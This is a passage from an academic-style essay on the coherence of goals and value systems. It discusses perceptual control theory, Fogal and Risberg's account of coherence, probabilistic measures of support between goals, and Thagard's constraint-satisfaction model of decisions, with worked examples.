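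The method can mislead when controllers conflict. If an observer added enough heat to warm the food premises by ten degrees without the machines, the two machines, each with a gain of 10, would let the temperature rise by only half a degree. The observer might infer that somebody wanted the room at about 7.6 °C, when nobody did.

Most of the quantitative evidence comes from tracking tasks. *A perceptual control revolution?* (Mansell and Carey, 2015) describes experiments that Powers published in 1978, in which people used a joystick to keep a cursor in a chosen state while a computer disturbed it. Their hand movements typically had little correlation with the cursor's position, which is surprising if people simply respond to what they see, but correlated highly with the disturbances they were cancelling.

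Powers and colleagues also fitted a model to a one-minute run in which a person followed a moving target. The person's tracking error was 10% of the target's range, and the model's error in matching her movements was 3.6%. The model included a delay of about 133 milliseconds between input and output, and without the delay the model's error rose to 6%. They had tuned the model to the same run it was tested on, so predicting new runs is a better test. *Perceptual control models of pursuit manual tracking demonstrate individual specificity* describes such a test with twenty adults, who each did three blocks of fifteen one-minute runs, the last block a week after the others. Models fitted to a person's first block simulated that person's later tracking significantly better than models fitted to other people.

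Marken, Mansell and Khatib (2013), in *Motor Control as the Control of Perception*, tested the hierarchy. They asked sixteen students to watch shapes moving around a screen and to keep one feature constant: the shape, the direction of motion or the order of sizes. Pressing a button restored the feature whenever it changed. Each task needed the same button press, so all three should have been equally fast if complex behaviour is slow because the brain needs time to assemble complex commands to the muscles. Among the fourteen students whose data the researchers analysed, control of shape was best at the fastest speed, 50 milliseconds a frame. Control of motion improved as the display slowed to 200 milliseconds a frame, whereas control of size order improved significantly only between 200 and 450 milliseconds.

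This result counts against the theory about muscle commands, but it is weaker evidence for a hierarchy of goals. People can see from one frame that a circle has become a square, but they have to compare frames to see a change of direction or sequence. Almost any theory in which people must see a change before responding to it would therefore predict some difference.

In all these tasks the experimenters told people what to aim for, so the results concern how people pursue a target, not how they come to have it. *Why Do We Need Computational Models of Psychological Change and Recovery* acknowledges that researchers have distinguished individuals' "control profiles" only in simple motor control, and that it is still unclear how to apply such models to change in therapy. Mansell does report a model of conflict, in which two opposed loops represent people who jump to conclusions when reasoning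 about probabilities. By varying the gains, his group could reproduce every outcome found in individuals' data. This is limited support for the model, because if some choice of gains fits any result, no result could count against it.

### Is a value like a set point?

*To Mix or Not To Mix?* applies the same feedback model to body temperature, satisfaction with a relationship and progress in a career. The model suits body temperature, since 35 °C and 40 °C are both bad for a person. But someone who values her marriage usually wouldn't try to make it less happy, however happy it became. Many values are like this, including knowledge and the safety of one's children. A set point is more like a target than a value, since someone who aims to read one book a week has a set point for books but not for knowledge.

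Some values without an upper limit have a natural reference level. *Utopian Goals* (Edvardsson Björnberg, 2008) discusses Sweden's Vision Zero for traffic safety as an example of a utopian or semi-utopian goal. There cannot be fewer than zero deaths, so zero works as a reference level even if the country only approaches it.

When a goal has no natural limit, a defender of the model could set its reference level too high to reach, but the compromise then depends on an arbitrary number. Suppose a lawyer who is paid by the hour wants to earn as much as possible but also wants to work only 30 hours a week. If the first goal has a reference level of 100 hours and both loops have the same high gain, she will work about 65. If the reference level is 150, she will work about 90. Both reference levels are meant to represent the same wish, so her values cannot determine which is correct.

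Albert Bandura and Edwin Locke, critics whom Mansell and Carey cite, argue that people create discrepancies as well as reduce them. For example, a runner who meets one goal may then set herself a harder one. Powers could answer that a higher loop raises the reference level of the lower one. This is plausible if she is training for a particular race, but if she just wants to keep getting faster, the higher goal has no fixed level either.

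Treating targets as single points can also make compatible goals conflict. Suppose one person is comfortable between 18 °C and 21 °C and her husband between 20 °C and 23 °C. Both are comfortable at 20.5 °C, so their goals do not conflict under the set definition. But if each has a loop aimed at the middle of their range, one loop will cool the room towards 19.5 °C while the other heats it towards 21.5 °C. If each loop instead counts the error as zero anywhere in the range, both can stay idle at 20.5 °C. The same change suits the woman with ten spare hours, who wants at least five hours for the orchestra and has no reason to cut a sixth.

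## Is the absence of conflict enough for coherence?

A woman who wants to learn to swim and to see more of her sister can probably do both. So can a man who wants to learn to swim and to get over his fear of water. Neither pair of goals conflicts, but the man's seem to fit together in a way the woman's do not. Philosophers disagree about whether coherence includes this fit.

Most recent writers on rationality do not require coherent attitudes to fit together. Worsnip reports in *Coherence* (2025) that philosophers who treat incoherence as a matter of form typically assume that attitudes are coherent as long as they are not incoherent. He and Benjamin Kiesewetter use "coherent" in much the same way in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on structural rationality. Fogal and Risberg argued in the *Philosophical Review* in 2025 that the assumption is false because it obscures the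 difference between attitudes that fit together and attitudes that are merely unrelated.

### Three sets of preferences

Their examples include three people with the following preferences:

- strawberries over apples, apples over cherries, and strawberries over cherries
- strawberries over apples, apples over cherries, and cherries over strawberries
- strawberries over apples, *Star Wars* over *Star Trek*, and talking with people over talking with parrots

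Suppose one person's preferences fit together, a second person's conflict because they run in a circle, and a third person's have nothing to do with one another. If coherence were only the absence of conflict, the first and third people's preferences would be equally coherent. Fogal and Risberg think they clearly are not.

Fogal, in *When Things Fail to Fit Together*, gives a similar example with beliefs. Tim believes that he is Superman, that Superman can fly, and that he can fly. His sister Tam believes that she doesn't care about Superman, that Superman can fly, and that Superman loves pasta. Neither sibling's beliefs conflict, but only Tim's fit together. Tim's beliefs are also absurd, so fitting together is no sign that a person's attitudes are reasonable.

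Fogal and Risberg explain the difference using a distinction from the philosopher Selim Berker. Two properties are *privative opposites* when one is the lack of the other, as with visible and invisible. Something can be neither only if the question doesn't arise for it, as with the fact that two plus two equals four. *Polar opposites*, such as pleasurable and painful, are mirror images of each other, and many ordinary things are neither. A foot massage, for example, can be pleasurable, painful or neither. Fogal and Risberg hold that coherence and incoherence are polar opposites. They compare the usual view, that coherence is only the lack of incoherence, to Schopenhauer's claim that pleasure is only the removal of pain, which overlooks the difference between enjoying a conversation and getting over a migraine.

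A defender of the usual view could reply that she uses "coherent" to mean "not incoherent" and can define her terms as she likes. Fogal reports that Worsnip prefers this reply. Fogal calls the absence of incoherence *weak coherence* and the positive property *strong coherence*. The reply deals with the verbal part of the dispute but leaves open whether a theory of clashes is defective if it cannot explain strong coherence.

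### Can a theory of clashes explain fit?

Many philosophers think structural rationality consists of requirements that forbid certain combinations of attitudes. These requirements have "wide scope", which means they forbid the whole combination without singling out an attitude to give up. For example, one forbids preferring *A* to *B*, *B* to *C*, and *C* to *A*. The person whose preferences run in a circle violates this requirement. The other two people violate none, so the theory treats them alike. Adding more prohibitions wouldn't help, because neither has a combination of preferences that anyone would want to prohibit.

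Other philosophers hold that attitudes are incoherent when at least one of them is bound to fail in some way. Fullhart and Martinez's account has this form, since if attitudes cannot all be satisfied, at least one must go unsatisfied. Fogal and Risberg argue against a natural extension of such accounts, on which attitudes are strongly coherent when at least one of them, or perhaps every one, is bound to succeed. Their counterexample is someone who intends to cause himself pain, believes he can do so only by causing someone else pain, and intends to cause someone else pain. His attitudes fit together as ends and means, but his belief may be false, he may carry out neither intention, and he may have no good reason for any of the three.

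In correspondence, Fullhart and Martinez suggested a better extension, on which attitudes are strongly coherent if, whenever some of them succeed, the others must too. If the man causes himself pain, and he is right about what this requires, then he also causes someone else pain. An anonymous reviewer proposed a matching account of incoherence, which says that attitudes are incoherent when the success of some rules out the success of others. Fogal and Risberg call this the most promising strategy for their opponents, but they think it has trouble with attitudes that cannot fail. Suppose that success means having good reasons, and that everyone necessarily has good reason to prefer happiness to suffering. Then whenever someone has good reason to believe that grass is hot pink, she also has good reason for that preference. The belief and the preference would count as coherent, although they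 are unrelated.

Fogal and Risberg also argue that a theory that fails for strong coherence is probably wrong about incoherence too. They reason that polar opposites usually share a dimension, as tall and short are both matters of height, so we should expect fit and clash to have similar explanations. This argument is weaker than their examples. A substance can be nourishing, poisonous or neither, and both properties concern its effects on the body. Cyanide is poisonous because it stops cells from using oxygen, and that explanation is not mistaken just because nothing similar explains why bread is nourishing. Likewise, some attitudes might clash because they cannot all succeed, while others fit together for a quite different reason.

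### Support and opposition between attitudes

Fogal and Risberg's own theory is that a set of attitudes is coherent to the extent that some of its members support others, and incoherent to the extent that some oppose others. A set is neutral if its members do neither. Attitudes can support one another in this sense even if the person has no good reason for any of them, as is the case with Tim's beliefs.

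Fogal and Risberg suggest finding out what a person's attitudes support by supposing that she had decisive reasons for them and asking what else she would then have reason for. Someone with decisive reasons to prefer strawberries to apples and apples to cherries would also have strong reason to prefer strawberries to cherries. So the first two preferences support the third and oppose a preference for cherries over strawberries. By contrast, decisive reasons to prefer strawberries to apples and *Star Wars* to *Star Trek* would give her no reason to prefer people to parrots, or parrots to people.

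A set that contains both support and opposition can be both coherent and incoherent to some degree. It is coherent on balance if it is more coherent than incoherent. Fogal and Risberg call unrelated members "junk" and allow that a set with junk can still be coherent. They leave open how to measure amounts of support and whether numbers can represent them.

One advantage of the theory is that it helps explain how people can sensibly revise their attitudes. Suppose someone intends to go for a run, believes that this requires getting out of bed, and intends not to get out of bed. Each intention, together with the belief, opposes the other intention. But the two intentions don't oppose the belief, because intending to do both things is no evidence that one can. She can therefore reasonably drop either intention because of her other attitudes, but she can't reasonably drop the belief because of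 her intentions. A wide-scope requirement forbids the combination of all three attitudes but doesn't distinguish between these ways of resolving it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many defenders of such requirements reply that separate principles govern which attitudes a person may base on which. This reply is consistent, but it uses two kinds of principle where Fogal and Risberg need only one.

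### A narrower notion with a different job

Worsnip distinguishes *formal* from *substantive* coherence. Attitudes clash formally when they fit a general pattern of conflict, whatever their subject, as when someone believes a claim and also its negation. Substantive coherence depends on what the attitudes are about and on the circumstances. The belief that a cat has muddy paws fits better with the belief that it has been outside than with the belief that it has not, but one has to know something about cats and mud to see this. If the owner knows that the cat has been playing in a tub of mud indoors, she can believe that it has muddy paws and has not been outside without any clash.

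Worsnip thinks the two notions suit different purposes. Coherentists about justification, who hold that beliefs are justified when they cohere, need the substantive notion. Otherwise they would have to accept that, in the ordinary case, someone who sees a cat's muddy paws is just as justified in believing that the cat stayed in as that it went out. Theorists of structural rationality usually use the formal notion, which lets them criticise a combination of attitudes without first settling what the person's evidence supports.

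Kiesewetter and Worsnip illustrate the value of a narrow notion of incoherence with someone who believes, on insufficient evidence, that the Orioles will win today's baseball game. If she has only overestimated the strength of her evidence, she has made a mistake, but her attitudes do not clash with one another. Calling her incoherent would lose the distinction between misjudging the evidence and believing something against one's own judgment of the evidence.

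This is a good reason to keep a narrow notion of incoherence, but it does not show that coherence is just the absence of incoherence. The first set of fruit preferences also has a formal pattern. If someone prefers *A* to *B*, *B* to *C*, and *A* to *C*, her preferences fit together whatever the letters stand for. So a philosopher could consider only the form of attitudes and still distinguish preferences that fit together from preferences that are unrelated.

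Defenders of the negative view have a stronger case if they say that this distinction doesn't matter for criticising people. Tam makes no mistake by having unrelated beliefs about Superman, and she would not become more rational by looking for connections between them. Fogal and Risberg themselves accept that unrelated attitudes are rationally permissible. The notion of a clash is therefore enough for a theory meant only to identify mistakes.

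The negative view is harder to defend in this way for goals. A purely formal notion would miss most conflicts between goals, including the one facing the woman with ten spare hours. People also set goals to achieve something, not just to avoid mistakes, so it matters to them whether their goals help one another.

### Goals that help one another

Edvardsson Björnberg holds that the absence of conflict is not enough to make a goal system highly coherent, because coherence also depends on whether the goals support one another. Support between goals often arises from the same circumstances as conflict. A government that reduces unemployment collects more tax, which it can spend on its other social goals. In many countries, the law makes marrying someone a way of securing that person's financial future. Sometimes two goals support a third only in combination. For example, getting a visa and a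 job offer might enable someone to move to Japan, though neither would help without the other.

Goals can support each other in this sense even when the attitudes behind them do not. The North Sea programmes helped lower unemployment, but an official who intends to draw them up is under no rational pressure to want lower unemployment.

Edvardsson Björnberg points out that an agent can easily avoid conflict by setting vague or trivial goals. Suppose a council resolves to value its heritage, to be open to new ideas, and to hold the elections it would have held anyway. These goals are unlikely to conflict, since almost anything the council does is compatible with the first two. But the first two give it hardly any guidance, and setting the third was pointless.

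If coherence required goals to support one another, the council's goals would not count as highly coherent, because none of them helps achieve another. But support can also be trivial. In another of Edvardsson Björnberg's examples, one goal is to remain a bachelor throughout the year and another is not to marry until next year. Anyone who achieves either goal automatically achieves the other. The two goals could hardly support each other more strongly, but only because they are the same goal listed twice. Edvardsson Björnberg requires that when a goal is divided into sub-goals, no two of them cover the same part of it. A similar rule for whole goal systems would stop people from making their goals more coherent by repeating them.

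She also suspects that support matters less in practice than conflict. Adding support may make a goal system more coherent without making it correspondingly better at helping the agent achieve her goals, so she focuses on conflict when she asks how coherent a rational agent's goals must be.

### Support as raised probability

Rosencrantz gives coherence among goals a probabilistic interpretation, based on a relation of support between subsets of a goal system. Edvardsson Björnberg also mentions a probabilistic definition, on which goal *A* supports goal *B* when p(*B* | *A*) > p(*B*). One simple way to measure how far two goals support each other is the ratio

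p(*A* and *B*) / (p(*A*) × p(*B*))

Tomoji Shogenji proposed this ratio in 1999 as a measure of coherence among beliefs. The denominator would be the chance of achieving both goals if they were independent. The ratio is above 1 when achieving one goal makes the other more likely, 1 when it makes no difference, and below 1 when it makes the other less likely.

Suppose a woman has a 40% chance of opening a bakery and a 50% chance of achieving a second goal. If the two were independent, she would have a 20% chance of achieving both. The table compares three possible second goals.

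| Second goal | Chance of achieving both | Ratio | Chance of the second goal if the bakery opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win a regional baking prize | 0.3 | 1.5 | 75% |
| Learn to swim | 0.2 | 1 | 50% |
| Sleep until eight every morning | 0.05 | 0.25 | 12.5% |

The bakery and the prize support each other, while the bakery and the swimming are unrelated. The bakery and the late mornings do not conflict under the set definition, because she can achieve both, perhaps by hiring someone to do the early baking. But opening the bakery makes her only a quarter as likely to sleep until eight.

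The ratio gives a sensible result for trivial goals. If she is certain to achieve *A*, her chance of achieving both goals is the same as her chance of achieving *B*, so the ratio is 1. If her chance of achieving *A* is 95%, the ratio cannot be higher than about 1.05, whatever *B* is. So goals she is almost certain to achieve come out as roughly neutral. The result is less sensible for repeated goals. If she lists the bakery twice, the ratio is 0.4 / (0.4 × 0.4), or 2.5, much higher than for the bakery and the prize.

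A high ratio also doesn't mean she can expect to achieve more. In all three cases, the expected number of goals she achieves is 0.4 + 0.5, or 0.9. With the prize as her second goal, she has a 30% chance of achieving both goals and a 40% chance of achieving neither. With the late mornings, these chances are 5% and 15%. If she would be happy with either goal and gains little from having both, she is better off with the late mornings, even though each goal then makes the other less likely. This gives some support to Edvardsson Björnberg's suspicion, although in real life goals that help each other often have better chances of success to begin with.

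Treating support as raised probability has a well-known difficulty. Edvardsson Björnberg cites Germund Hesslow's 1976 argument that a cause can make its effect less likely, for instance by making a more effective cause less likely. Hesslow's example was the contraceptive pill, which can cause thrombosis but also prevents pregnancy, another cause of thrombosis.

The same thing can happen with goals. Suppose a man wants to complete a bookkeeping course and to get a job at a certain firm. His chance of getting the job is 10% if he does nothing, 30% if he completes the course, and 60% if he does an internship instead. If he is equally likely to do the course or the internship, his overall chance is 45%. Completing the course helps him compared with doing nothing, but it counts as conflicting with the job because it leaves his chance below 45%. This is awkward if "support" is supposed to mean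 that one goal contributes to another. It may still be the right result for someone choosing his goals, because the course would replace the internship, which would help him more.

The opposite mistake, assuming that two goals help each other because they tend to be achieved together, is worse for planning. A farmer may want good harvests of both wheat and barley, and rain makes both more likely. The ratio is then above 1, but neither crop helps the other. If she concluded that growing wheat was good for her barley, she might keep a wheat field that she would do better to sell.

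It is also doubtful that any single measure is correct. In *Bayesian Epistemology*, Bovens and Hartmann argue that no probabilistic measure can rank every set of information by its coherence, and that only a partial ranking, which leaves some sets uncompared, is possible. Reasonable measures can also rank pairs of goals differently. A second simple measure divides the chance of achieving both goals by the chance of achieving at least one. For the bakery and the prize, this gives 0.3 / 0.6, or 0.5. Suppose two other goals each have an 80% chance of success, with a 75% chance of achieving both. The second measure gives this pair 0.75 / 0.85, or about 0.88, which ranks it above the bakery and the prize, while the first measure gives it 0.75 / 0.64, or about 1.17, which ranks it below them.

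Fogal and Risberg object that probabilistic measures of coherence are too narrow, because it is hard to see how they could apply to preferences, hopes or fears. They also doubt that the measures work for every belief. It seems incoherent to believe that it will rain while believing that one's evidence does not support this, yet neither claim makes the other much less likely. The objection is less serious for goals, because a goal has a target and one can ask how likely an agent is to meet it.

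But a single ratio can hide something that Fogal and Risberg's approach would show. Suppose running gives a student more energy for his studies but takes time away from them, and the two effects cancel exactly. The ratio is 1, as it is for the bakery and the swimming, even though his goals are related, because running both helps and hinders his studies. Knowing this could benefit him. If he ran to the library instead of taking the bus, he might keep the energy and lose less time.

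## Modelling a value system as a network of weighted constraints

A woman choosing between two jobs may find that each would help some of her goals and hinder others. Knowing how well any two goals fit together is not enough to decide what to do about all of them at once. Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997), in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, treat this as a sorting problem. They wanted a definition of coherence that would apply equally to beliefs, perceptions, legal principles and plans.

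The *elements* of their networks can be goals, actions, beliefs or anything else that a person can accept or reject. Two elements that fit together have a *positive constraint* between them, and two that conflict have a *negative constraint*. Each constraint has a weight. The task is to divide the elements into a set *A*, which the person accepts, and a set *R*, which she rejects. A division satisfies a positive constraint if it puts both elements in the same set, and a negative constraint if it puts them in different sets. The score of a division, *W*, is the total weight of the constraints it satisfies, and the most coherent division is the one with the highest score. Even that division may leave some constraints unsatisfied.

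Positive constraints add to the score, so the model distinguishes goals that help one another from goals that are merely unrelated. Fogal and Risberg think an account of coherence should make this distinction.

Dividing *W* by the total weight of all the constraints gives a measure of coherence that does not depend on the size of the network. The best division always scores between a half and one. Tossing a coin for each element would give each constraint an even chance of being satisfied, so some division must satisfy at least half the total weight. A best score of 55% is therefore very poor. Thagard (1997) notes in *Coherent and Creative Conceptual Combinations* that even the best available division may be too incoherent to accept. He was writing about how people interpret odd phrases, but the same is true of plans, so someone whose best plan scores 55% should probably look for other options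 before settling for it.

### Actions and goals in the same network

Millgram and Thagard (1996), in *Deliberative coherence*, had already applied this approach to decisions, on the view that choosing the right plan is often choosing the more coherent one. Thagard (2001), in *How to Make Decisions*, lists the theory's six principles, which are roughly as follows:

1. *Symmetry.* If one action or goal coheres with another, the other coheres with it.
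2. *Facilitation.* Actions that together help to achieve a goal cohere with the goal and with each other. They cohere less when the goal requires more of them.
3. *Incompatibility.* Two actions or goals are strongly incoherent if a person cannot achieve both, and weakly incoherent if it is difficult to achieve both.
4. *Goal priority.* Some goals are desirable for reasons that have nothing to do with coherence.
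5. *Judgment.* Whether one thing helps or hinders another can depend on the person's factual beliefs.
6. *Decision.* People decide by assessing the overall coherence of their actions and goals.

Under the principle of symmetry, the network doesn't record which of two elements is for the sake of the other. Taking the bus helps a traveller get to the airport, but not the reverse, and the network has only a single constraint between the two. It therefore cannot by itself settle whether values that depend on each other in a circle are justified, although Thagard and Verbeurgt think it helps to answer the charge of circularity.

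Millgram and Thagard wrote a program called DECO, short for "deliberative coherence", that applies these principles. Each action or goal is a unit with an activation between −1 and 1. Units with a positive constraint between them tend to become active together, while units with a negative constraint tend to suppress each other. A special unit that is always active is linked to the goals that have priority. The program updates the activations until they stop changing, and the person accepts the actions and goals that end up above zero.

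Thagard and Millgram tried DECO on an anecdote about Howard, a decision theorist who cannot decide whether to take an offer from Harvard. A philosopher suggests that he calculate his expected utility, and Howard protests that this is a serious matter. They gave him nine goals, with priority for scientific understanding, his family's happiness and his own happiness. Moving would help with prestige, salary, excitement and his intellectual environment, and staying would help with his own comfort and his family's. DECO accepted moving and rejected staying. When they also gave priority to the two comfort goals, DECO favoured staying.

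The usual advice for such decisions is to rate each option on each goal, multiply each rating by the importance of the goal, and add up the results. Thagard's main objection is that this method treats the importance of each goal as fixed. He describes students who at first want above all to have fun at the weekend, then realise that fun matters less to them because it conflicts with studying for an important exam. In DECO, even a goal with priority can lose some or all of its activation because of its relations to other goals.

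### A choice between two jobs

Suppose a woman has two job offers and can take only one. A demanding job (*J*) would help her career (*C*). A part-time post (*P*) would give her time for her family (*F*) and would be slightly better for her health (*H*). The weights are:

- positive constraints: *J*–*C* 3, *P*–*F* 3, *P*–*H* 1
- negative constraint: *J*–*P* 4
- priority for accepting a goal: *C* 2, *F* 2, *H* 1

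A priority works like a positive constraint between the goal and something she always accepts. The weights add up to 16. The table shows the most important of the 32 ways to divide five elements.

| She accepts | She rejects | Weight she misses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *P*, *F*, *H* | *J*, *C* | priority of *C* (2) | 14 |
| *P*, *F*, *H*, *C* | *J* | *J*–*C* (3) | 13 |
| *J*, *C* | *P*, *F*, *H* | priorities of *F* and *H* (3) | 13 |
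| *J*, *C*, *F*, *H* | *P* | *P*–*F* and *P*–*H* (4) | 12 |
| all five | none | *J*–*P* (4) | 12 |

In the best division, she takes the part-time post, keeps her family and health goals, and gives up her career goal. No division in which she takes only the demanding job scores more than 13.

The priorities determine which of the two jobs she chooses. Without them, she could satisfy every constraint by accepting *P*, *F* and *H* and rejecting *J* and *C*, or by doing the reverse. Van Rooij and Wright raise the general problem for the model in *The Incoherence of Heuristically Explaining Coherence*. If a person swaps everything she accepts for everything she rejects, the score stays the same. For beliefs, they say, this implies that people are as justified in believing any statement as in believing that it is false.

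Thagard and Verbeurgt can reply that this affects only what they call *pure* coherence problems, which favour no particular elements. In a *discriminating* problem, some elements have priority, but the person may still reject them. The woman's problem is of this kind, and the swap lowers her score by a point because family and health together have more priority than her career. The reply is good, but it means her choice of job depends on something other than coherence.

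### Should giving up a goal count as coherence?

The woman satisfies the constraint between the demanding job and her career goal by rejecting both, which gains her 3 points. If she took the same post but kept the career goal, she would score 13 instead of 14. In the model, she is therefore more coherent if she gives up her career goal than if she keeps it without the demanding job.

This way of scoring is often sensible for beliefs. A detective who gives up the theory that the butler committed the murder should also give up any belief about the butler's motive that he held only because of that theory. It can be sensible for goals too. If the demanding job was the only way into her profession, she may do well to give up the career goal she can no longer achieve. But if there are other ways in, turning down one job is a poor reason to give up the profession. The model treats these two situations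 alike because the weight of 3 represents how much the job would help her career, not whether her career requires it.

The scoring can also distort the choice between the jobs. If the demanding job turns out to be even better for her career, and the weight of *J*–*C* rises from 3 to 4, she scores 15 out of 17 with the part-time post and at most 14 with the demanding job. However high that weight rises, the part-time post stays one point ahead, because she can always satisfy *J*–*C* by rejecting both *J* and *C* and losing the 2 points for her career. Multiplying and adding gives a more plausible result. With the original weights, the demanding job is worth 3 × 2 = 6 and the part-time post 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7. When *J*–*C* rises to 4, the demanding job is worth 8, more than the part-time post's 7.

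One solution is to require her to accept all three goals. Thagard and Verbeurgt call a problem *foundational* if it has elements that a person must accept. With the original weights, the part-time post would then score 13 and the demanding job 12, and her career would count as a goal she had failed to serve. If *J*–*C* rose to 5, the demanding job would win by 14 to 13, so its benefits would matter again. But she could no longer revise her goals as Thagard's students did, which was supposed to be the model's advantage over simple calculation. A better solution is to give credit for rejecting both an action and a goal only when the goal depends on the action.

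Even then, a high score would not show that she had given up the goal for a good reason. The fox in Aesop's fable decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, and this makes his attitudes fit together better. The woman may have thought carefully about what she wants, or she may have persuaded herself that she never wanted a career. She may also still value her career after she has stopped pursuing it as a goal, which would give her a reason to reconsider if a less demanding job in the same profession comes up.

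### Finding the best division

Checking all 32 divisions of five elements is easy, but 100 elements have about 1.27 × 10³⁰ divisions. A computer that checked a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all. Thagard and Verbeurgt show that a much faster method that always works is unlikely to exist.

The proof uses a problem called MAX CUT, in which a host wants to seat guests at two tables so that as many feuding pairs as possible are separated. If we treat each guest as an element and each feud as a negative constraint with a weight of 1, the most coherent division is the best seating plan. A method is efficient if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of elements. Any efficient method for maximising coherence would therefore also solve MAX CUT efficiently. But MAX CUT is at least as hard as a large class of problems for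 which nobody has found an efficient method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Problems at least this hard, including maximising coherence, are called *NP-hard*.

This result concerns the general problem, but some networks are easy to solve. If all the constraints can be satisfied together, one can accept any element and work outwards, since each constraint determines whether to accept or reject the next element. A network with few actions can also be easy. Suppose someone has 100 goals and three possible actions, and every constraint on a goal links it to an action. She has only eight combinations of actions to consider, and for each combination she can decide about each goal separately. Howard's problem is more complicated because his goals also affect one another.

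Thagard and Verbeurgt describe five algorithms. The exhaustive one checks every division, so it always finds the best one, but it is impractical for large networks. The incremental one takes the elements in an arbitrary order and accepts or rejects each, whichever satisfies more weight, rejecting it if there is a tie. The result can depend on the order. If the woman considers her career first, then the demanding job, the part-time post, her family and her health, she ends up with the demanding job and a score of 13. If she starts with her family, then the part-time post, the demanding job, her career and her health, she ends up with the part-time post and a score of 14. Thagard and Verbeurgt don't recommend this method, but they suggest that people with limited attention and memory may sometimes reason this way.

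The greedy algorithm starts with a random division and repeatedly moves whichever single element raises the score most. It can get stuck before reaching the best division. If the woman starts by accepting only *J* and *C*, no single change raises her score above 13, and she would have to change her mind about all five elements to reach 14. Running the algorithm again from different starting points helps, but doesn't guarantee the best division.

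The connectionist algorithm, which DECO uses, updates every unit at once. A unit's *net input* is the sum of its neighbours' activations, each multiplied by the weight of the link. In one version of the rule, a unit with activation *a* and a positive net input *n* moves to

0.95*a* + *n*(1 − *a*)

so a unit at 0.5 with a net input of 0.2 moves to 0.575. If the net input is negative, (1 − *a*) becomes (*a* + 1), and the unit moves towards −1. Thagard and Verbeurgt acknowledge that such a network may never settle, or may settle on a division that isn't the best. They report good results in practice, however. A related program for scientific and legal reasoning settled within 200 cycles in every case they had tried, including some with more than 150 propositions.

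The fifth algorithm uses semidefinite programming, which Michel Goemans and David Williamson had applied to MAX CUT. It is the only efficient algorithm of the five with a strong guarantee, an expected score of at least 0.878 times the best possible. On the examples Thagard and Verbeurgt tested, the greedy, connectionist and semidefinite algorithms gave equivalent results except when there were ties.

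A guaranteed score does not ensure a decision similar to the best one, because a division can score close to the maximum and still differ from the best division to any extent, as Blokpoel and van Rooij (2025) point out in the textbook chapter *Coherence*. For the woman with two job offers, 0.878 of the best score is about 12.3. Accepting only the demanding job and her career scores 13, which is well within the guarantee, but it puts every element on the opposite side from the best division.

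They connect this with a criticism by Millgram, who helped to develop the model but came to doubt it, and who published *Coherence: The Price of the Ticket* in 2000. They report his objection that the model wrongly equates maximising coherence with approximating the truth. A set of beliefs could be almost maximally coherent and still be mostly false, even if the most coherent set were entirely true. The same applies to goals, since a plan could be almost maximally coherent and still recommend the wrong job. If the scores are close because the jobs are about equally good, this matters less. But the woman would need some other reason to think they are, since a gap of one point may only reflect the weights she happened to choose.

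### Do shortcuts explain how people decide?

Van Rooij and Wright argue from the hardness result that if people can only carry out efficient computations, they cannot maximise coherence in every possible network. So either Thagard and Verbeurgt's model is wrong about what people do, or the networks people face have some special property that makes coherence easy to maximise. Thagard and Verbeurgt instead offer algorithms that usually do well. Van Rooij and Wright reply that this confuses attempting a computation with explaining how people achieve it. When a shortcut doesn't find the most coherent division, people can't both use the shortcut and find that division.

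Howard's decision may be such a case. Suppose we use the numbers that Thagard and Millgram gave DECO as the weights, and give the two comfort goals the same priority as the others. The best division that accepts moving but not staying leaves constraints with a total weight of 2.5 unsatisfied, while the best that accepts staying but not moving leaves 4. Moving therefore scores higher, and would still do so if we gave incompatibilities more weight relative to everything else. But DECO favoured staying. If people decide as DECO does, they don't choose the more coherent option, at least in this case.

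Thagard and Verbeurgt could say that people only approximately maximise coherence, which is reasonable as a claim about coherence scores but predicts very little about what people choose, since opposite decisions can have similar scores. They would do better to look for the special property that van Rooij and Wright ask for. Many everyday decisions involve only a few actions, which may be enough to make them manageable.

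The objection has less force if the model is meant as a standard for judging value systems. A delivery company may be unable to find the shortest route through 100 towns, but one route can still be shorter, and therefore better, than another. Likewise, one plan can be more coherent than another even if nobody can find the most coherent plan. But it would be unfair to criticise someone for missing a division she had no practical way of finding.

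### Where do the weights come from?

Thagard and Millgram gave nearly all of Howard's constraints the same weight because they did not know enough about his goals to vary the weights. They thought the pattern of relations matters more than the numbers, since people rarely know exactly how much an action will contribute to a goal. But the numbers matter a good deal for the woman with two job offers, because the two jobs tie at 14 out of 17 if the priority of her career rises from 2 to 3.

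Guarini (2003) argues in *Connectionist Coherence and Moral Reasoning* that a person generally can't work out the weights from decisions she is already confident about. He is criticizing Thagard's use of the model in ethics, where the elements include moral principles, judgments about particular cases, factual claims and goals. Thagard hopes that people who discuss their constraints will come to agree on them, but concedes that he has no algorithm for setting the weights. Guarini points out that people who agree about every past case may still have different weights, and so may disagree about the next one.

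Suppose two friends of the woman both think she should take the part-time post. One would give her career a priority of 1.5 and the other 2.5, and they agree about everything else. Then the post moves to an office with a long commute, so it no longer helps her health. The first friend's priorities still favour the part-time post, but the second's now favour the demanding job. We can't tell from their earlier agreement which priority is right.

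Guarini also argues that the score depends on how people count their principles. If an action is right only if it maximises happiness, then keeping a promise is right only if it maximises happiness, and the same is true of breaking one. Someone who lists these two narrower principles has more positive constraints than someone who lists only the general one, so her view can score higher even though it contains nothing new.

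Goals have the same problem. Suppose the woman replaces "career" with two goals, promotion and professional reputation, each with a priority of 2 and a link of 3 to the demanding job. The demanding job now wins by 18 to 17, although she cares about the same things as before. She could avoid this by splitting the old weights between the two new goals, but she would have to recognise that they are parts of one goal, and the network doesn't contain this information.

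Guarini's main objection, in his view, is that people cannot use overall coherence in an argument. To defend one set of views over another on this basis, a person would have to know which has the higher score, and few people could work that out for more than a handful of beliefs. Thagard accepts that people are not conscious of the process and holds that they are aware only of its result, an intuition that one option is better. He cites an experiment by Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler in which students who analysed their reasons for preferring certain strawberry jams ended up further from expert opinion than students who didn't.

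The experiment suggests that unconscious judgments about jam can be better than deliberate analysis. It does not show that the unconscious process maximises coherence, and it would not help the woman explain her decision to someone who disagreed. She can still give ordinary reasons, for example that the part-time post would leave her evenings free. But those reasons refer to particular constraints, whereas in the model her decision is right because of the whole network. Guarini's objection is therefore strongest where people owe each other a justification, as they often do in ethics.

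### Conflicts among three or more

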